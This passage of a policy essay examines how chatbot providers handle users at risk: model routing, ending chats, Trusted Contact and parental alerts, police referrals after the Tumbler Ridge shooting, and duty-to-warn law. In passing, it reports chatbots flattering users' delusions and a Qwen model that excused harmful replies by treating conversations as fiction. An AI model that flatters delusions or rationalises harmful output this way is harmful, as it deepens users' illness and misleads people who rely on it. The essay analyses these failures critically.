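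Both laws' detection duties cover only suicide and self-harm, so neither would require an operator to notice a delusional spiral, a harmful attachment or a planned attack. The notices also do little to counter delusion. In the Human Line Project's reports, the most common delusional theme was that the AI was conscious, and a statement that the chatbot is not human does not contradict that belief and may even fit it. Users may also see the notice and then read a message in which the chatbot claims to have feelings, which is another reason to correct such claims for everyone.

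### Switching to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system being tested routes each message separately, that any switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask.

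*DelusionEval* tests this response fairly because it has a new model take over conversations that another model has already steered badly. On that evidence, handing a chat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 would greatly reduce delusional replies. Anthropic's results are mixed. When Opus 4.5 took over old conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, it responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. But it corrected only 10% of the possibly sycophantic conversations. A model that takes over midway also treats the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction.

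Many users objected to OpenAI's system, including some who were paying for a particular model and did not get it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers", and notes that users could not turn the switching off. When OpenAI later invited questions online, it received more than 1,200 comments within hours, many about the router. The Decoder reports that the triggers often seemed minor, such as venting.

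Part of the trouble was how often the system intervened. The Decoder points out that OpenAI had first presented it as a safeguard for "acute distress", but Turley's description covered any sensitive or emotional topic. A very large number of users discuss such topics, and most people who discuss a breakup are not in danger. Switching models also resembles, on a smaller scale, the sudden change that upset Replika's users. A provider could avoid much of the resentment by switching only when there are stronger signs of danger and telling users when it does. If its default model is already as safe as the replacement, it doesn't need to switch.

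### Limiting memory or role play

The evidence for limiting a chatbot's memory is indirect. Longer histories made replies worse in *DelusionEval*, so starting a fresh conversation might produce better ones. Moore and colleagues also suggest that memory between chats, which their test left out, may be one reason the original conversations were worse than the reruns. But a fresh start would erase what the chatbot had learned about a user's illness or earlier suicidal thoughts. A narrower limit would stop the chatbot from carrying forward its own false claims, such as that the user's formula works, while keeping the rest.

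Role play raises a similar problem. Stopping it would prevent a companion chatbot from agreeing to be united in death with someone like Jaswant Singh Chail, but it would also end a harmless story that a healthy user has been writing for a year. Reasoning does not reliably help a model tell these cases apart. When Moore and colleagues read the reasoning of a large Qwen model, they found that the model often excused harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or metaphor.

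The provider should have a person check the case before imposing either limit on an adult, because a healthy user could lose so much. It should also store the memories so that it can restore them if the flag was wrong. As a milder step, the chatbot could pause the story and ask, out of character, whether the user means what they have written.

### Ending the chat

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company planned to begin introducing the safeguards within weeks.

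Ending a chat stops the user from getting more help with a plan in that conversation, but it may not change their intention. They can start again elsewhere, and the provider can then no longer see what they are planning. Ending the chat also removes any good influence the chatbot might have had. If Replika had ended the conversation when Chail first mentioned assassination, his companion would never have sent the message that, by his account, led him to give himself up.

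False alarms are a serious problem because violence is so rare. The illustrative detector described earlier would end more than 100 harmless chats for every dangerous one. Waiting for several ended chats before pausing an account may not help much, since a crime novelist could trigger the same detector every evening. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to including the number of automatically ended chats in its promised safety reports. Without that number and the share of those chats that turned out to be harmless, outsiders cannot judge whether the system is accurate enough.

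Refusing a request is often a better first step than ending the chat. The chatbot can decline to explain how to get a weapon, keep talking and try to calm the user down. OpenAI's announcement also says ChatGPT will give all users, flagged or not, less detail about past mass attacks and the attackers, whatever their reason for asking. This will frustrate historians and journalists, but they can use other sources. Ending the chat makes more sense when the user keeps pressing for help with an attack and the chatbot's replies no longer make any difference. An explicit threat should also go to a human reviewer, because ending the chat does not protect the intended victim.

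### Better replies and better outcomes

Nearly all the evidence above concerns what the chatbot writes, not what happens to the user. OpenAI's clinicians, for example, found 42% fewer undesirable replies about emotional reliance from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but that result does not show how many fewer people gave up their friends. A reply can follow every guideline and still have no effect on a user who has stopped listening, or it can lead the user to switch to a chatbot that agrees with them. Aquilina and colleagues say their measures do not capture clinical outcomes, and Moore and colleagues warn that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe.

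Some research does measure people. *DelusionEval* cites a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, whose title says that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". It also cites a paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose title says that such AI makes human interaction "feel more effortful and less satisfying over time". Both titles support correcting sycophancy for everyone, but neither directly concerns banners, switches or ended chats.

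Trials of therapy chatbots give reason for caution. *Lost in Delusion* notes that two early chatbots, Woebot and Tess, reduced symptoms in the short term, but systematic reviews found limited advantages over other active treatments. It also cites a review of 160 studies of mental health chatbots, few of which had reached the stage of testing whether the chatbot worked.

A large provider could run the missing trials. It could randomly assign flagged users to one of two responses, such as a banner or a direct question, and ask them three months later about sleep, work, friends and hospital treatment. Suppose that after three months, 10% of users who got the banner had become seriously ill, compared with 8% of those who got the question. The trial would need about 3,200 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. At the rate of possible psychosis or mania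 that OpenAI reported in 2025, ChatGPT would have enough participants even if only one in 20 of the users flagged for those signs agreed to take part. Clinicians would first have to agree that both responses were acceptable, and the existing safeguards for suicide and violence would have to stay on for everyone.

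## Telling a relative, a friend or the police

A user can ignore a helpline banner, and a better reply from the chatbot doesn't protect someone the user is planning to attack. In such cases the provider may need to tell another person, who can knock on the door, remove a weapon or drive the user to hospital. But the provider cannot take the information back, so a false flag can harm a healthy user much more than it would if the provider responded only inside the conversation.

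### Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults choose someone for ChatGPT to alert if they seem to be in danger of harming themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can name someone else.
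3. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. When they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first.
4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text message or app notification. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encourages the contact to check in. It includes a link to advice but nothing from the chat.

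The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. This avoids the main faults of Samaritans Radar, which sent subscribers alerts about people who had never agreed to it. The alert also reveals so little that if a novelist is flagged by mistake, the result may be no worse than an awkward phone call.

The weakness of these alerts is that people have to sign up for them. An alert might have helped Sophie Rottenberg, whose parents and best friend did not know about her suicidal thoughts. But a person who hides such thoughts from everyone has little reason to name a contact. The warning in step 3 also gives users time to remove the contact or switch to another chatbot. Warning them still seems right, because they may decide to call the contact themselves, and fewer people would sign up if alerts were sent without their knowledge.

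If many people did sign up, meeting the one-hour target would take many reviewers. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, about 1.8 million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them had a trusted contact, reviewers would have 18,000 cases a week. At ten minutes each, those cases would be full-time work for 75 people, even without any false flags. If 20% had a trusted contact, the work would take 1,500 people.

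OpenAI bases the feature on expert guidance that social connection helps protect people from suicide. This guidance is a good reason to involve a friend, but it does not show that sending them an automated message works. The friend might be asleep, or might panic and say something hurtful.

### Alerts about delusion or reliance

Trusted Contact covers only self-harm, so it would not have alerted anyone to Allan Brooks's belief in his formula.

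Relatives could be especially useful when someone is deluded, because they can see whether the person is sleeping, working or spending their savings. But an alert about delusion would be harder to write than one about self-harm, because "your sister may be losing touch with reality" is close to a diagnosis, while "self-harm came up" only names a topic. Most alerts from the illustrative psychosis detector would also be wrong unless a reviewer checked them before they were sent.

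Alerting the wrong person can also make things worse. Treuer and Incze's patient was convinced her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's replies. If the provider had sent him an alert, she would have had real evidence that he was in contact with the company behind the chatbot. A controlling partner might insist on being a user's contact, which is a good reason to keep transcripts out of the alerts.

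Users could specify in an advance plan who should be alerted if they show signs of delusion, and what the alert should say. Telling a relative about a user's reliance on a chatbot is hard to justify, because it is rarely an emergency and an adult who is worried about her own use can show her family the figures herself.

### Alerts to parents

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems and reviewers detect possible acute distress. They do not get access to the conversations. OpenAI says it sends only what they need to keep the child safe, by email, text message, push notification or all three. In August 2026, the company planned to add alerts about eating disorders within weeks, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

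These alerts depend on the link between the accounts. Without it, OpenAI may correctly predict that a user is 15 but not know who her parents are.

If the provider had alerted Sewell Setzer's mother to his suicidal messages, she might have learned about the chatbot before his death. But a system that detects only acute distress could have missed the earlier months in which he became attached to the chatbot. A provider needs less justification to protect a child than to protect an adult, so it could reasonably tell parents about severe reliance too, after first raising the concern with the child.

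Sometimes a parent causes the distress. A girl may be writing about a violent father, or a boy may be afraid that his parents will find out he is gay. Reviewers should look for this before they send anything, and they need someone else to contact, such as a child protection service.

### How OpenAI decides to tell the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said its human reviewers could report a user to the police if they judged the user to be an imminent threat to others, Gizmodo reported. In the same statement, OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

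The statement came amid coverage of a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The Wall Street Journal had reported that a man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT supported his belief that she was plotting against him. In a case like that, the relative a provider might alert is also the person in danger. She would need a clear warning, and a vague request to check in on her son could put her at greater risk.

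By April 2026 OpenAI had described the process in more detail. Reviewers read the flagged conversation in context and look for patterns in the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or refer the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date.

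### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, set out what the company had known in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence:

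- In June 2025 an automated system detected the attacker's ChatGPT account. Reviewers considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".
- After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account. Its system for finding banned users who return had missed it. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.
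- By the time of the letter, 26 February 2026, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria. O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

The detector flagged the first account about eight months before the attack. OpenAI promised to reassess the thresholds of its automated systems periodically, but a more sensitive detector would have made no difference for that account.

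The threshold for telling the police did make a difference. It is harder to judge whether it was unreasonable at the time, partly because only parts of the conversations have become public. Suppose 1,000 banned accounts a year look as worrying as this one did, and one of them belongs to a future attacker. Referring them all would report 999 other people to the police, and would prevent the attack only if the police found enough evidence to act. If there are only ten such accounts, the case for referral is far stronger. Only OpenAI knows roughly how many accounts its new criteria would catch.

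OpenAI's response also failed. It banned one account, and the attacker used another. A provider needs options between a ban and a police referral. For example, it could ask an independent threat assessor about the case without naming the user, or review the case again a month later.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the new criteria with experts "several months ago", but did not say when they took effect. If they were in force before the attack, OpenAI could have found the account by applying them to users it had already banned. Whenever a provider loosens its criteria, it should review recent cases that it narrowly decided not to refer. This requires keeping those users' conversations for longer, which reduces their privacy.

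NBC Palm Springs reported that families of the victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries. To win on OpenAI's failure to tell the police, they would probably have to show that the company owed the victims a duty and that a referral would have prevented the attack. In 2025, Canada's federal privacy law let companies disclose personal information without consent if someone's life was in danger, but it did not require them to.

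### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. That is one referral in the quarter for every 6 million weekly users. Prevent receives about 200 referrals a week in England and Wales alone, though many of those concern people who have made no threat.

OpenAI also seems to volunteer information about violence more often than governments urgently request it, since it received only 28 emergency requests in the first half of the year. Its own criteria for disclosing it therefore matter a great deal.

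Rijo notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many involved threats to particular people, or how many led to arrests or charges. The company also gave no figures for earlier quarters, so outsiders can't tell how much the number has risen since Tumbler Ridge.

The company says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and links to two news reports as support, one about an arrest in Brazil and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. OpenAI chose these two examples from more than 200, so they don't show how often it reports someone by mistake.

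OpenAI may give more information in a Community Safety Report, which Constantin also describes. OpenAI has promised to publish the first edition in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and a new one every six months. The report will include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of banned accounts or referrals by country.

The most useful figures would cover every stage of a case: how many accounts the system flagged, how many were read by reviewers, how many were banned, how many were referred to the police, and what the police found. To learn what the police found, OpenAI would have to ask them about every referral. Even then the answers would be ambiguous, as they are for Prevent. An arrest doesn't prove that someone was dangerous, and the police may take no action against someone who is.

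Reports of child sexual abuse are much better organized. OpenAI says it sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs in the United States. American law requires companies to report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of, and the center passes the reports to the right police force.

A similar center for threats of violence could give each case a second review, combine reports about one person from several companies and keep statistics on mistakes. But it would also hold a central file of people suspected of violent thoughts, most of whom might never have hurt anyone. Violent messages are also harder to judge than child abuse images, which are usually illegal in themselves, because a message may be fiction. I would therefore want the center to assess cases and delete the weak ones quickly.

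### The arrest in Brazil

OpenAI referred the Brazilian case to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police in the state of Espírito Santo then arrested a 36-year-old man. According to Correio Braziliense (2026), they accused him of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support, and said he had recorded the details in ChatGPT. Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho* reports that police arrested him on 19 June, one day before the date he had allegedly chosen for the killing.

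According to a later account that Rijo describes, which cites the BBC, the man had discussed the plan for two months, along with attacks on police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

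If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life with a day to spare. That would be a stronger argument for acting on a flag than any trial of helpline banners could provide. The case also shows how little time there may be when a warning has to pass through an American company, an American agency, a foreign ministry and a state police force.

The lawyer's objection is serious even if the man is guilty. A message such as "yes, the second one" can't be understood without the reply before it. The replies might show that ChatGPT had proposed a story, as Jaswant Singh Chail's companion proposed role play. They might also count against the man, if ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to stop and he had argued back. The judge in Chail's case could weigh both sides of the conversation.

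His release does not settle the matter. The order to stay away from his son suggests that the authorities still saw a danger, but it isn't a finding that he planned a murder.

### What the law asks of therapists

Therapists have faced the same choice for decades. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

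Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds, or by professional standards should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Other states have since adopted different rules, and some allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

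The therapist in this case did tell the police, although readers often remember otherwise. A provider that reports a threat against a named person to the police should therefore also ask them to warn that person, and should check whether they did.

The ruling concerned therapists, and it fits chatbot companies less well because their reviewers are in a worse position to judge a threat. A therapist has met the patient, can ask whether he means what he said, and judges a few dozen people, while a reviewer at OpenAI reads the words of a stranger, one of more than a billion users. A legal duty to report everything a reviewer "should have" recognized would push companies to refer almost any violent message, because they would be sued for missing an attack but usually not for making a mistaken referral. It would be easier to defend a narrower duty to act when trained staff have read a conversation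 and concluded that a threat against identifiable people is serious.

A duty to warn may also backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted such laws, and estimated in a 2014 paper that mandatory duties raised homicides by 5%. Patients may have stopped talking about violence, or therapists may have avoided violent patients. The states may have differed in other ways, so the figure is uncertain. But a chatbot user can leave more easily than a patient can, by switching to an app that doesn't monitor threats or running a model on his own computer.

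Canadian law helps interpret the word "imminent", which was central to OpenAI's decision on Tumbler Ridge. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist reveal what a man accused of a violent sexual assault had told him in confidence about plans to kill sex workers in Vancouver. The court looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of death or serious injury, and imminence. It added that a threat could be imminent without a date if it was clear and serious enough to create a sense of urgency. By that standard, the eight months between the ban and the attack would not by themselves have ruled out a referral, but the messages would still have had to be clear enough.

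### Facebook and police welfare checks

Facebook has used a similar system to send police to people's homes. In 2017, it began running a model on posts and live videos to find users who might be suicidal. The signals included comments from friends, such as "Are you ok?" Reviewers checked what the model flagged and could ask local emergency services to visit the person (a "welfare check"). Facebook did not use the system in the European Union because of privacy laws there.

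In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. That is almost ten a day, but the figure doesn't show how many were in danger or what happened to them afterwards. The New York Times found a case in Ohio in which a woman told a police officer that she was not thinking of suicide. The officer was not convinced and told her she had to go to hospital, either voluntarily or in custody. The officer may have been right, but once Facebook had called, the woman's denial was not enough to end the matter.

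A visit can also turn violent. About one in five people in The Washington Post's count of fatal shootings by American police had a known mental illness. This figure doesn't measure the risk of a welfare check, because the count covers many other kinds of encounter and leaves out visits that ended peacefully. Still, someone who believes the government is watching him may react badly when armed officers arrive because of something he typed in private.

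For a suicidal or deluded user who isn't threatening anyone else, a provider should first try a trusted contact or a crisis line. If there is no time for that, it should ask for a mobile crisis team of mental health workers where one exists. Police are a better choice when the user has a weapon and has threatened someone else.

Friends could also see many of the Facebook posts, and their comments helped the model and the reviewers tell a joke from a cry for help. But nobody else reads a user's conversation with ChatGPT, so the police may be the first people outside the company to question what it means.

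### What a referral should contain

A police officer who receives a referral knows nothing about the user and may never have used a companion app. The provider should send:

- **Both sides of the relevant conversation**, in order and with dates, starting early enough to show how the subject of violence came up.
- **The reasons for concern and the reasons for doubt.** In Chail's case, a fair summary would have included his stated intention to kill the Queen, the app's role play and his claim to be a Sith.
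- **What is missing.** If the user never mentioned a weapon or a date, the referral should state this plainly.
- **How sure the provider is of the user's identity**, including whether several people may share the account.
- **Any intended victim**, with a request that the police warn them.
- **What the provider has already done.** If it has banned the account, the user may be angry and will know that somebody has read the messages.
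- **A named person at the company** who can answer questions at any hour. OpenAI has promised Canada direct points of contact with its police.

The provider should leave out unrelated material, such as the user's messages about his marriage or health. But this may remove needed context, such as evidence that he writes thrillers. The provider could at first send only the relevant conversation and preserve the rest, so that a court can order its release to the prosecution or the defence.

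A referral should not include a risk score on its own. An officer who reads "97% risk of violence" may not know that, because violence is so rare, the detector could be right in fewer than 1% of the cases it flags. If the company knows how many of its past referrals the police judged serious, that figure would be far more informative.

### Redress for someone wrongly reported

OpenAI lets users appeal its enforcement decisions, such as bans, but its account of the process does not mention a way to appeal a referral. Offering an appeal before a referral would rarely be possible, because it could warn an attacker, so the user needs a remedy afterwards.

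The user first has to find out that the provider shared his information. In 2025, Canada's federal privacy law required a company that disclosed someone's information under the emergency exception to tell that person in writing without delay. A provider could adopt a similar rule everywhere and briefly postpone the notice if the police explain why telling the user would be dangerous.

He should then receive an exact copy of what the provider sent. If the provider left out the chatbot's replies or confused him with someone else who used the account, it should send a correction to every agency that received the referral. Agencies may pass the first report on further than the provider intended, as happened when one went from OpenAI to the FBI and then to two levels of government in Brazil. The GDPR already gives people rights to see and correct their data, and generally requires companies to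 send corrections to whoever received the original.

Someone outside the team that made the referral should review the complaint and be able to restore the account and remove the flag. The reviewer should ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the team knew, as well as whether the user turned out to be harmless. If only the outcome counted, staff would learn to fear making any referral that might not end in an arrest.

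If a man who spent 54 days in custody is innocent, none of this gives him that time back. A provider that reports hundreds of people a year could set aside money for legal costs and lost wages when it has sent incomplete or misleading evidence. It would then share the cost of its mistakes, which now falls almost entirely on the people it reports.
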